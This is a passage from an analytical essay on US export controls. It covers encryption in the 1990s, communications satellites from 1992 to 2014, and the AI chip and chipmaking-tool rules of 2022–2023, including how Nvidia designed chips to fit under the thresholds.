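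Some firms stayed quiet about the export controls. Companies told the National Research Council in confidence that criticism might count against their next licence application. Firms that did a lot of business with the Pentagon also feared for their contracts, much as arms makers did.

### Code as speech

Civil-liberties lawyers could also argue that software code was speech, an argument computer makers could not make about servers. In 1994 an engineer, Philip Karn, asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* with a disk containing the computer code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. Officials reasoned that typing it in took extra work and introduced errors, and that allowing the disk would make it hard to refuse similar software. Karn sued, and a court dismissed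 the case in March 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had more success in court. In February 1995 he sued over the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He called the rule a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel let the case, Bernstein v. United States, go ahead and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision a few months later to rehear the case. Kehl and colleagues describe the rulings in these two cases and a third, Junger v. Daley, as mixed. The suits put the licensing rules at risk but did not overturn them.

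### The intelligence and police case

American police with a court order can tap a telephone, open mail or inspect bank records. Unbreakable encryption would let a suspect defeat such an order, whether police were investigating fraud or a bomb plot. Intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, many of which were still unencrypted. Senior officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, but delaying it would let the agencies keep reading those messages for longer.

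Mass-market software worried the police more than specialist programs such as PGP, which a user had to find, install and remember to use. Encryption built into a browser or word processor would also protect people who had never thought about security, including careless criminals. The 40-bit limit applied to these mass-market products, and the FBI told the National Research Council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption inside the United States. American users complained about this effect, but it benefited the police.

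The government weakened its case by overstating how safe 56-bit keys were from its own agencies. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes a witness who told a Senate subcommittee that breaking one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. In July 1998, EFF's machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. If a small charity could build such a machine, so could the government. However, 56 hours is still too long for a kidnapping, and the search was short partly by luck, since it found the key after covering only a quarter of the possibilities.

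### Lost sales and foreign products

The industry's estimates of its losses varied enormously.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6 to $9 billion | Revenue "at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3 to $6 billion | Encryption products, in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30 to $60 billion | Associated computer systems, in 2000 |
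| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35 to $95 billion | Losses over five years |

The highest estimate for a single year is 375 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates measure different things. Customers bought Lotus Notes, for example, to help office teams work together, but they might reject it if its encryption was weak. An analyst could count the lost sale as the value of the encryption, the price of the program or the price of the whole computer system. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected rapid growth.

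Officials replied that they approved nearly all licence applications. Firms said the approval rate was high because they did not apply when officials had told them informally that they would refuse.

The argument over foreign availability also depended on which products were counted. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and critics of the controls often cited its survey. Many of the products were American, and the company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of those for which it had brochures. The National Research Council read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses in the products, including a British one that accepted a one-character key. American products were not clearly better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected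 files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Foreign buyers could easily get a separate encryption program, but not a foreign equivalent of Lotus Notes. The exporters had a good argument that controls could not keep encryption from a determined buyer, but much less evidence that foreign rivals were already taking their main customers.

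The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. It wanted to allow free export of products using DES, the government's 56-bit standard, if firms showed officials how the products worked. This would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but two years later EFF built a machine that could break it.

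### The SAFE bill

Many members of Congress wanted to go further. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill of February 1997 would have affirmed Americans' right to use and sell encryption and relaxed the export controls. ProPublica's *H.R.695* lists 258 cosponsors, well over half the House. In July the International Relations Committee approved the bill unanimously after rejecting an amendment to weaken it, according to CCIA's *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997).

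In September the Intelligence Committee approved a very different bill. The substitute text, by Porter Goss, the committee's Republican chairman, and Norman Dicks, a Democrat, circulated on the Interesting People mailing list. It would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give police with a court order immediate access to readable text. A bill meant to free exports would now have imposed the first domestic controls on encryption, and the House never voted on it.

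Supporters tried again in 1999. Five committees approved the new bill, but some rewrote it (Gregson, *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House*). The Intelligence Committee replaced the whole text with its own. The Armed Services Committee renamed its version the *Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act* (House Committee on Armed Services, 1999). Its chairman, Floyd Spence, supported the computer makers' amendment a year later. But that amendment only shortened a waiting period, while the SAFE bill would have taken away a tool that the FBI and NSA used every day.

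### The decontrol of January 2000

Congress could not relax the export controls on encryption, but the executive branch did. In 1996 Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. The administration at first let companies export encryption with longer keys only if they agreed to keep copies of the keys, but dropped this condition under pressure from industry and public-interest groups. In September 1999 the White House announced it would lift nearly all limits on retail encryption, whatever the key length, and the change took effect in January 2000.

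Kehl and colleagues, who work for a think tank that favours strong encryption, give much of the credit to the campaign. The Washington Monthly credits Clinton's trade policy, and adds that even the NSA agreed that controls no longer made sense once people in Baghdad could download strong foreign software. The campaign helped to defeat Clipper and made the conditions on exports harder to defend, but it was slow. Computer makers won their largest decontrols in 1993 and 1995 without any public movement, while the encryption campaign, despite having far more supporters, did not succeed until 2000. A likely reason is that encryption controls also had organised beneficiaries. The public's gain from export thresholds for computers was remote and scattered, whereas the FBI and NSA knew exactly what they would lose if encryption were decontrolled.

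### Failure or useful delay?

The controls did not keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, since major powers designed their own and a hostile government could pirate American software. They had some success in delaying its spread. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the controls had held back the use of encryption worldwide, because American firms dominated the software market and foreign firms had not offered substitutes. The size of the effect is uncertain. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength, so lack of interest must explain part of the delay.

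The delay probably mattered most for targets that lacked the skill or money to protect themselves, such as small companies and poorer governments. It also harmed ordinary users, because the same weak products left them open to thieves and foreign spies. The value of the intelligence gained is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against this harm. But the tradeoff worsened every year, as breaking a 40-bit key went from requiring a network of workstations to requiring only a $400 card.

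## Communications satellites, 1992 to 2014

While the Clinton administration was giving up its limits on encryption, Congress was tightening limits on communications satellites. In October 1998 it put all of them on the munitions list by law, whoever the customer was, and the industry needed 14 years to win even a partial reversal. The defeat is surprising because the industry consisted of a few large companies with commercial customers around the world.

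### Cheap rockets and a divided industry

The US government helped cause the shortage of American launches that sent satellite makers to China. It had required American companies to launch commercial satellites on the Space Shuttle, which left private rocket makers with little business. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, the government grounded the fleet, and within months a European Ariane rocket exploded too. China had just begun offering its Long March rockets to foreign customers. According to Lamb, the 1988 agreement that let these rockets carry American satellites was a concession to the satellite makers as well as to Beijing.

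Because an operator pays for both the satellite and the launch, cheap Chinese launches helped Hughes and Loral sell satellites, but they took business from American rocket makers. The US government tried to satisfy both sides with quotas and minimum prices. Under an agreement of March 1995, China could launch up to 11 more satellites into high orbit, at prices no more than 15% below those of American competitors. Some firms had interests on both sides, including Lockheed Martin, which built both satellites and rockets. According to Lamb, Americans in the 1980s worried much more about China's low launch prices than about its missiles.

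The satellite makers expected rapid growth. American, Russian, Chinese and French rockets launched about 35 satellites in 1997, and analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the number could rise tenfold within a decade. Hughes and Loral wanted the Asian part of that market.

### From the State Department to Commerce

In 1990 the United States was the only country that controlled communications satellites as munitions. That November President Bush ordered officials to move dual-use products off the munitions list unless doing so would endanger national security. In October 1992 the State Department transferred authority over about half of the commercial satellites on the list to the Commerce Department. It kept authority over those with any of nine features that officials considered militarily useful. According to The Space Review, these features included resistance to jamming, motors that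 could restart in space and antennas that could aim a narrow beam.

Ordinary commercial designs soon had such features. Iridium, a planned satellite telephone network, needed large antennas and direct links between satellites, which only the armed forces had used before. By 1995 the nine tests had become unworkable, according to CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), a report by a commission of satellite experts. A State Department working group wanted to narrow the tests but keep control of the satellites, and the secretary of state agreed. Commerce appealed to the White House. In March 1996 Clinton ordered that control of the remaining communications satellites move to Commerce, and the change took effect that autumn. State Department officials, who had lost an important responsibility, lobbied Congress to reverse the decision.

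The other departments kept a say in satellite licences. The Commerce official who chaired the interagency committee could settle most disputes over dual-use goods, but the U.S. House Select Committee notes that disputes over satellites went to a majority vote. The know-how for designing and making satellites also stayed on the munitions list, as did rockets.

### Three explosions

Under the munitions rules, a company needs a licence to help foreigners design, build or repair anything on the munitions list, even if it uses only public information. Lamb asks what purpose such a rule could serve. One answer is that an experienced engineer can save foreign engineers a lot of trial and error by knowing which published solution fits a particular fault. The rule caused trouble whenever a Chinese rocket failed, because satellite makers and their insurers wanted the fault repaired before they risked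 another satellite.

On 21 December 1992, a Long March rocket carrying Optus-B2, a satellite Hughes had built for an Australian operator, exploded. Hughes concluded that the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch, had probably failed, while the Chinese at first blamed the satellite. Hughes worked with the Chinese investigators without a licence. It later said that a Pentagon monitor had given spoken approval, but the surviving records only partly support this.

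The same type of rocket exploded with another Hughes satellite, Apstar-2, on 26 January 1995, and Hughes again suspected the fairing. It asked the Commerce Department, which had licensed the satellite, for permission to give China its findings. The licensing officer assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, but it was part of the rocket and therefore under the State Department's jurisdiction. Nobody at Hughes corrected the mistake, and the officer approved the release without consulting State or Defense.

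Hughes had by then spent months working with Chinese engineers. A Pentagon review, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that the company had pointed out "serious flaws" in how the Chinese calculated the forces on a fairing. Hughes had also shown them how to improve their coupled loads analysis, which works out how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. The Chinese government denied needing the help. It said, in a rebuttal that FAS (1999), a group of American scientists, published online, that other Long March rockets still used the same kind of fairing, without reinforcement, and had flown successfully. Lamb nevertheless reports that the fairings on two launches in late 1995 drew partly on Hughes's recommendations.

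The third failure led to the most serious accusations. On 15 February 1996, a new model of the Long March rocket carrying Loral's Intelsat-708 satellite veered off course at take-off and hit a village. China first reported six deaths, while Lamb puts the number of dead and injured at more than a hundred. Insurers refused to cover the next launch without an outside review, so the Chinese launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to lead one. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and several other Western aerospace companies.

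Chinese investigators had traced the crash to a broken connection in one part of the guidance system. The reviewers thought this did not fully explain the flight data, suggested other places where the fault might be, and recommended tests. The tests showed that the fault was in one of those places. Loral had faxed the reviewers' report to China in May 1996 without asking the State Department, and the Pentagon found out when one of its export officials read about the review in a trade paper.

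Loral later said publicly that the Chinese had found the cause alone and that the reviewers had merely agreed with them. But the Chinese gave up their original explanation after the tests, which is hard to reconcile with Loral's account. The exchange was also extensive, as 22 Chinese participants attended the Beijing meeting and the reviewers interviewed more than 100 engineers and technicians with no American monitor present.

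American agencies disagreed about the damage. The Pentagon's export office concluded in 1997 that "United States national security has been harmed", and analysts at the Air Force and the State Department had similar concerns, but the CIA found no proliferation problem. Lamb writes that none of the government's investigations found actual harm, but the Pentagon's conclusion contradicts this. A 1998 interagency review meant to resolve the disagreement concluded that China might have found the fault sooner because of the report, and that exposure to Western diagnostic methods could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable.

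Better reliability makes a missile more likely to reach its target, though it does not extend the missile's range or improve its aim. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. The American advice may have contributed, as may China's own engineers and the insurers who were pressing them to improve their quality control.

The Justice Department investigated Loral and Hughes but brought no criminal charges. The State Department reached three civil settlements, whose totals included money the companies would spend on their own compliance.

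| Company | Date | Settlement | Of which paid to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | $13 million | $8 million |
| Loral | January 2002 | $20 million | $14 million |
| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought its satellite business | March 2003 | $32 million | $20 million |

Lockheed Martin's case concerned a study of a Chinese kick motor, the small rocket that moves a satellite into its final orbit. Lamb writes that Loral admitted its violations, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the company's announcement that it had settled "without admitting or denying the government's charges". The State Department had accused Hughes and Boeing of 123 violations. Both companies expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that such help could aid missile development.

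### A scandal and a law

In February 1998 Clinton waived the Tiananmen sanctions so that Loral could export Chinasat-8, although the Justice Department was already investigating the company over Intelsat-708. The national security adviser had passed on the department's warning that a waiver might badly damage any prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996.

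The *New York Times* reported the investigation on its front page on 4 April. The Democrats were already in trouble over foreign money from the 1996 campaign, and one fund-raiser, Johnny Chung, told a grand jury that $100,000 of it had come from a Chinese military official. A story about missiles, China and a rich donor was more interesting and easier to follow than the details of export licensing. Newt Gingrich and Trent Lott, the Republican leaders of the House and Senate, had both favoured looser export rules but changed sides. They joined critics ranging from Nancy Pelosi, a liberal Democrat, to defence hawks such as Duncan Hunter.

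Investigators never showed that Schwartz had bought the waiver. The head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force wrote in a memo that summer that the matter "likely did not merit any investigation", but the press did not obtain the memo until 2000.

Gingrich announced a select committee, led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate technology transfers to China. The next day, the House voted to prohibit satellite exports to China. On 17 September, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to return all communications satellites to State Department control. House members had hardly debated this change, because they had approved it in a bundle with dozens of unrelated amendments. Clinton strongly opposed it but signed the bill, the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act, on 17 October. On 11 September, the House had released the independent counsel's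 report on his affair with Monica Lewinsky, and it impeached him in December.

Lamb argues that the impeachment fight left Clinton without the time or political strength to resist. The fight must have made resistance harder, but any president would have hesitated to veto the annual defence bill over satellites.

The Cox report came too late to affect the vote on the law. The committee approved a classified version on 30 December 1998 and published a declassified one the following May. It concluded that two decades of Chinese technology acquisitions, through satellite launches and by other means, had harmed American security. But it cleared Motorola of critics' suspicion that the company had helped China build a device for releasing two satellites from one rocket, which might also release several warheads from one missile. The committee found that China had built the device itself to Motorola's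 specifications.

The law took effect on 15 March 1999. Presidents could no longer move communications satellites to the Commerce list on their own authority. Before missile equipment or technology could be exported to China, the president also had to certify that the export would not measurably improve Chinese rockets or missiles and would not harm the American launch industry. The second condition protected American rocket makers from competition, regardless of the security risk.

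Some supporters expected those rocket makers to win back business. *Common Ground*, a 2000 column by Mowry, the head of the satellite makers' trade association, explains why they were disappointed. European companies provided more than 70% of the insurance for American launches, and they needed technical data before they would cover one. Sharing that data counted as an export, so even launching an American satellite on an American rocket for an American customer required an export licence.

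### The security case

The law's supporters had a better argument than the scandal that helped them. China's satellite rockets and long-range missiles shared most of their technology and came from the same companies and engineers, so every launch fee went to an industry that also armed the Chinese military. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, argued that the most useful thing China could learn was "intangible technology", such as how to check a design or assure quality, which no customs officer could intercept.

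The Commerce Department's record also counted against it. One licensing officer had approved the release of rocket know-how to China without consulting a rocket expert. Three Hughes satellites were launched from China in 1995 and 1996 with no Pentagon monitor, because monitoring came only with State Department licences. An Air Force officer who had monitored other launches said Hughes employees were often careless about what they discussed even when monitors were present.

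Some doubted that advice on launch rockets would improve China's missiles much. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Long March was longer than the missile it was based on, bent more in flight and carried a much bigger nose cone, or fairing. China's missiles in service at the time had no fairings, though a future submarine-launched missile might have one.

A greater weakness is that the law did little to address the offences. Helping China with its rockets already required a State Department licence in 1992, 1995 and 1996, whichever department controlled the satellite. Loral had exported Intelsat-708 itself under State Department licences. Officials had already closed the gaps that the cases exposed. After 1996, Commerce licences required Pentagon monitors, and the licence for Chinasat-8 required separate permission for any investigation of a failed launch.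 Moving every satellite to the munitions list added little to these safeguards in China, but it imposed arms export rules on sales to Canada and Sweden. Washington never asked its allies to treat satellites as munitions, so a Chinese buyer could still buy from Europe.

### Why the industry did not stop it

Hughes had lobbied successfully against sanctions in 1993, so the satellite makers knew how to fight restrictions. Lamb gives several reasons why they did not fight in 1998, besides their parent companies' defence business: the industry was small and fragmented, free traders in Congress were busy with other issues, and its opponents cared much more about the issue. About 40 congressional staff, analysts, journalists and others who called themselves the "Blue Team" had been meeting since early in Clinton's second term to oppose closer ties with China. One of them, the congressional aide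 William Triplett, was known for telling State Department officials that reporters were pursuing a story, then telling reporters that the department was about to change its policy.

The companies also had reason to fear the officials who would license their next sale. Anonymous industry sources told Lamb that opponents had threatened them with licence refusals. CSIS found similar caution after the law passed. The Pentagon expanded its monitoring to cover launches in the United States, and its monitors could join conference calls and look through company databases. The manufacturers did not object, partly because many depended on defence contracts.

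Lamb's explanation is mostly convincing, although Lamb thinks the law was a mistake and tends to credit its success to tactics. Loral and Hughes were also under criminal investigation for the conduct Congress was debating, so they made poor spokesmen for the industry. The computer makers had faced similar embarrassment over the Russian weapons laboratories, but they had a standing coalition to speak for them and depended less on the Pentagon. They also had no rival industry at home that stood to gain from tighter controls.

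### Did the law destroy the American lead?

Critics of the law often cite a collapse in the American share of the satellite market. The published figures all show a steep fall but measure different things. CSIS gives figures for parts suppliers, from a talk by a Lockheed Martin executive. Mowry's cover contracts for geostationary satellites, the main commercial type, which stay above one point on the equator. The estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*, from late 2000, came from the same trade association. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* covers a longer period, and Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* looks back after the 2014 reform.

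| Source | American share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Satellite parts | 90% in 1995 | 56% in 2000 |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% |
| Freethink | Orders for commercial communications satellites | about 80% in the late 1990s | about 50% in 2000 |
| Los Angeles Times | World satellite market | 75% | 45% in late 2000 |
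| Mowry | Contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% from 1995 to 1999 | 38% from January to July 2000 |

The fall from 90% to 56%, which critics like to quote, is the weakest evidence against the law. The first figure predates the law by four years, and two figures five years apart cannot show when the decline happened. Lamb dates the second figure to 1999, which would leave the law less than ten months to have any effect. Mowry's figures fit the law's timing better, but they compare five years with seven months in a market of perhaps 30 orders a year, where a few contracts can change the result substantially.

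The number of orders is more informative than the shares. The Los Angeles Times counted 16 orders for American geostationary satellites in 1998 and 13 in 2000 up to the time of writing, while European orders rose from 6 to 16. The American share of these orders fell from 73% to 45%, although American firms received only three fewer orders. If European orders had stayed at 6, the American share would still have been 68%, so most of the fall came from European growth. The question is how many of the ten extra European orders American firms would have won under the old rules.

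American firms probably lost some satellite contracts because of the export rules. A Singapore company cancelled a $450 million order for two Hughes satellites after the State Department objected to a Chinese launch. The Canadian Space Agency, citing the export rules, moved a $75 million contract from an American company to an Italian one. Arabsat, a regular Lockheed Martin customer, chose a European manufacturer in 2003, mainly because it feared delays. No Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules in the years after 1999, and at least six Chinese orders went to European and Israeli firms. The Space Review estimates the total loss at $2.5 billion to $6 billion over about six years, including contracts on which American firms chose not to bid. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on conversations with executives.

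Delay was the main disadvantage for customers who could still buy American satellites. The State Department said in 2000 that licences needing review by other agencies took an average of 50 days to process, while Mowry put the average for all licences at 100 days. Major manufacturers later reported averages of 104 days in 2000 and 169 in 2001. A buyer who had borrowed $100 million at 8% would pay about $3.7 million in interest during a 169-day delay, and would also lose the satellite's earnings for that time. These losses were significant, but a lower European price could easily have mattered as much.

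The strong dollar, which rose 7% to 8% in 2000, made European satellites cheaper, and CSIS considers it the best alternative explanation for the American satellite makers' losses. To test this, CSIS looked at airliners, which American and European firms also compete to sell. The American share of airliner orders fell in 1999, as it did for satellites, but recovered in 2000. Exchange rates alone therefore do not explain the losses, though a comparison with one other industry is weak evidence.

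European competition explains more of the decline in the American share. European governments were supporting their space industries and encouraging mergers, and the merged companies' satellites were getting better and cheaper. China, India, Israel and Russia were also entering the market. An American share of 75% or more was very unlikely to last, whatever Congress did.

The telecoms slump hurt every manufacturer, so it explains falling sales better than it explains a falling market share. Worldwide revenue from making satellites dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and operators ordered only four commercial satellites in 2002. Loral filed for bankruptcy in July 2003, but it had also invested more than $1 billion in Globalstar, a satellite telephone company that had gone bankrupt.

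American firms therefore lost their Chinese customers and some orders elsewhere because of the law, which sped up a decline that would have come anyway. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion and adds that export controls were the only one of these causes that Washington could change.

### Parts makers and "ITAR-free" satellites

The law did its most lasting damage to the makers of parts. Its drafters later said they had meant it to cover only large communications satellites, but the State Department applied it to all satellite technology, including components. A single $15 American part was enough to bring a $100 million European satellite under American control. One affected part was a heat sensor that railways had used since the 1950s to detect overheated bearings. Because satellites use the same sensor to tell the warm Earth from cold space, officials now required an arms export licence for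 it. Two years later they were still arguing about whether it belonged on the list.

Boeing could increase its export licensing staff from 3 to 20. Small manufacturers of batteries or solar panels had no licensing department, and foreign sales were often a large part of their business. European companies had opposed the law too, because they relied on American parts and customers, but once it was in force they looked for suppliers at home. The French company Alcatel developed a satellite with no American parts, which it advertised as "ITAR-free". Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

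US export law stopped American companies from helping China, but it also gave Europeans a reason to develop the parts that China could no longer buy from the United States. Satellites built with these European parts instead of American ones could be exported to China and launched on Chinese rockets. China also developed its own commercial satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

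Some of the law's supporters had second thoughts. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had accused people in the industry of betraying their country. By late 2000 he was willing to consider letting the Commerce Department license satellite exports to allies again, though he blamed the State Department's slowness rather than the law. The State Department had introduced faster licensing for NATO members and other close allies in July 2000, 14 months after Congress told it to. David Garner, a retired Air Force officer who had helped to draft the law, told a satellite conference in 2007 that "we didn't get it right."

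### The partial return to Commerce

The industry lobbied for years to undo the change. Presidents had loosened the computer speed limits on their own, but they could not do the same with this rule. When the Obama administration moved less sensitive military items to the Commerce list, it could not include satellites.

In late 2012, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 restored the president's power to take commercial satellites off the munitions list. The State Department published a shorter munitions list in 2014, and many commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's control later that year. The State Department kept control of some satellites that take high-resolution pictures of the Earth, although the industry argued that other countries had similar ones. Congress also kept the ban on exports to China. American manufacturers could again sell to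 countries such as Canada and Sweden under commercial rules, but they still could not use the cheap Chinese rockets that had first drawn them to China.

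## The chip and chipmaking-tool controls of October 2022

The satellite law became a standard warning against controlling new technologies. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for public comment on controls on emerging technologies, including AI, and received 245 responses by the January deadline. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that such controls would suit AI poorly. The United States had few monopolies in the field, and anyone could send an algorithm over the internet. More than half of the top AI researchers in the country were foreign nationals, and strict rules on sharing know-how might drive them away.

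They made one exception, for the equipment and expertise used to design and produce AI processors. Controls on these might work because a few democracies, including the United States, still had an edge in them. Three years later the Biden administration based its China policy on that exception.

### What the rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October. The bureau, BXA's successor at the Commerce Department, argued that China was using AI and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. It also argued that Chinese policy had joined civilian and military industry so closely that exporters could no longer tell where a product would end up. The rule therefore applied the same thresholds to civilian and military buyers,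 unlike the computer rules of 1996.

An AI chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Like the old MTOPS rating, the score is theoretical, because officials use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

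The rule also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, chip factories and toolmakers. Certain machines that deposit thin layers of metal on chips needed a licence for export to anywhere in China. For factories that made advanced chips, the rule covered every item under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, however ordinary. "Advanced" meant processors at roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, and memory chips above set levels.

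Americans needed a licence to ship even foreign equipment to such a factory, to arrange its shipment or to service it. An American engineer working for a European company in China could therefore break American law by repairing a European machine without one.

Many of the chips were made outside the United States. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan. The bureau covered these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which gives Washington jurisdiction over some foreign goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. The bureau also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and the surveillance company Dahua.

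Officials would presume that most licence applications should be refused, but would judge exports to Chinese factories owned by American or allied companies case by case. Companies outside China could keep using Chinese suppliers for certain assembly and testing work until April 2023. The bureau expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and computers. By the first public briefing, Kendler, the official in charge of export licensing, had received more than 100 written questions (Kendler, 2022).

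The bureau considered the matter urgent, so it issued the rule without first asking for comments. Chip companies could respond only once the rule was in force, whereas the computer makers of the 1990s had negotiated each new threshold in advance.

### Designing chips to fit the thresholds

Nvidia's A100 barely reached both of the rule's thresholds, with a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,992. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both, Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with its newer and much faster H100, calling the Chinese version the H800.

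| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Score per mm² of chip | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia needed a licence to sell the A100 to China but not the H800, even though the H800's processing score was more than three times as high.

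Officials limited data exchange because a large AI model does not fit on a single chip. Engineers split it across many chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle, but engineers can reduce this idle time by rearranging the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, though the slower links made training less convenient.

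In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange threshold and introduced performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, also reported a lower band, starting at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

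Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If an H100 were split into eight equal chips, each would score about 1,980, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 19.4. Ten equal chips would score about 1,580 each and escape the control, but the buyer would have to connect all ten to do the work of one H100.

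Nvidia designed its next Chinese chip, the H20, around the new limits. Its score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 limit for a chip with that score. Because the rule no longer limited data exchange, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold, the department would control it the next day. But Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 2025, when a separate dispute over the chip began.

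Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, use the H20 to argue that hardware thresholds cannot work. In November 2024 Tencent, a Chinese games and internet company, released Hunyuan-Large, a language model it had trained on H20s. Its engineers used only part of the model for each piece of text, did much of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers and divided the model's data among the chips. Gupta and colleagues found that these methods produced results comparable to those of leading open models. Because software keeps improving, a chip that stays under a fixed threshold can do more each year.

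The example is convincing about the threshold but less so about the whole policy. *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while its processing score is only about 15% of the H100's. Memory accounts for some of the difference, because the H20 has 96 gigabytes, more than the usual H100. But a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 for heavy calculation, and would pay for the extra electricity and space. American laboratories can use the same software methods on better chips, so more efficient training does not by itself close the gap.

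The computer makers of the 1990s had lobbied to have thresholds raised. Nvidia could also lower its chips' performance to stay under the thresholds, so it could keep its Chinese customers without persuading officials to loosen the controls, at least until officials changed the formula.

### Chip designers and toolmakers

The companies that make chipmaking tools had fewer such options. The three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that deposit layers on a silicon wafer, etch patterns into them or check for faults. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, the step in which light prints a circuit's pattern on the wafer. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines sell much more widely.

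The table shows the share of each company's revenue that came from China. The first column covers financial years that ended in 2022 or early 2023, and the second covers years that ended in 2024 or early 2025.

| Company | Product | About 2022 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 21% | 13% |
| Applied Materials | Tools | 28% | 37% |
| Lam Research | Tools | 31% | 42% |
| KLA | Tools | 29% | 43% |
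| ASML | Tools | 14% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | Tools | about 24% | about 44% |

After two years of controls, all five toolmakers depended more on China than before. They sold about $38 billion of equipment there in 2024, roughly two-thirds more than in 2022. The controls closed off the most advanced Chinese customers, but sales to the rest of the market grew quickly. Chinese companies were buying machines before the rules could tighten further and building many factories for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly left alone.

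China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell for a different reason. Nvidia's Chinese revenue nearly tripled, from $5.8 billion to $17.1 billion, but demand for AI grew even faster elsewhere. Losing China would have hurt Nvidia less than it would have hurt the toolmakers, although Nvidia did not act as if it believed this.

The toolmakers' boom did not last. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, puts China at about 20% of ASML's sales. The three American companies together still made around $19 billion in sales to China in 2025.

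### Why American toolmakers wanted their rivals controlled

The October 2022 rule restricted American toolmakers first. Allied governments had not yet agreed to similar controls, so a Chinese chipmaker that could no longer buy an etching machine from Lam for an advanced factory could seek one from Tokyo Electron.

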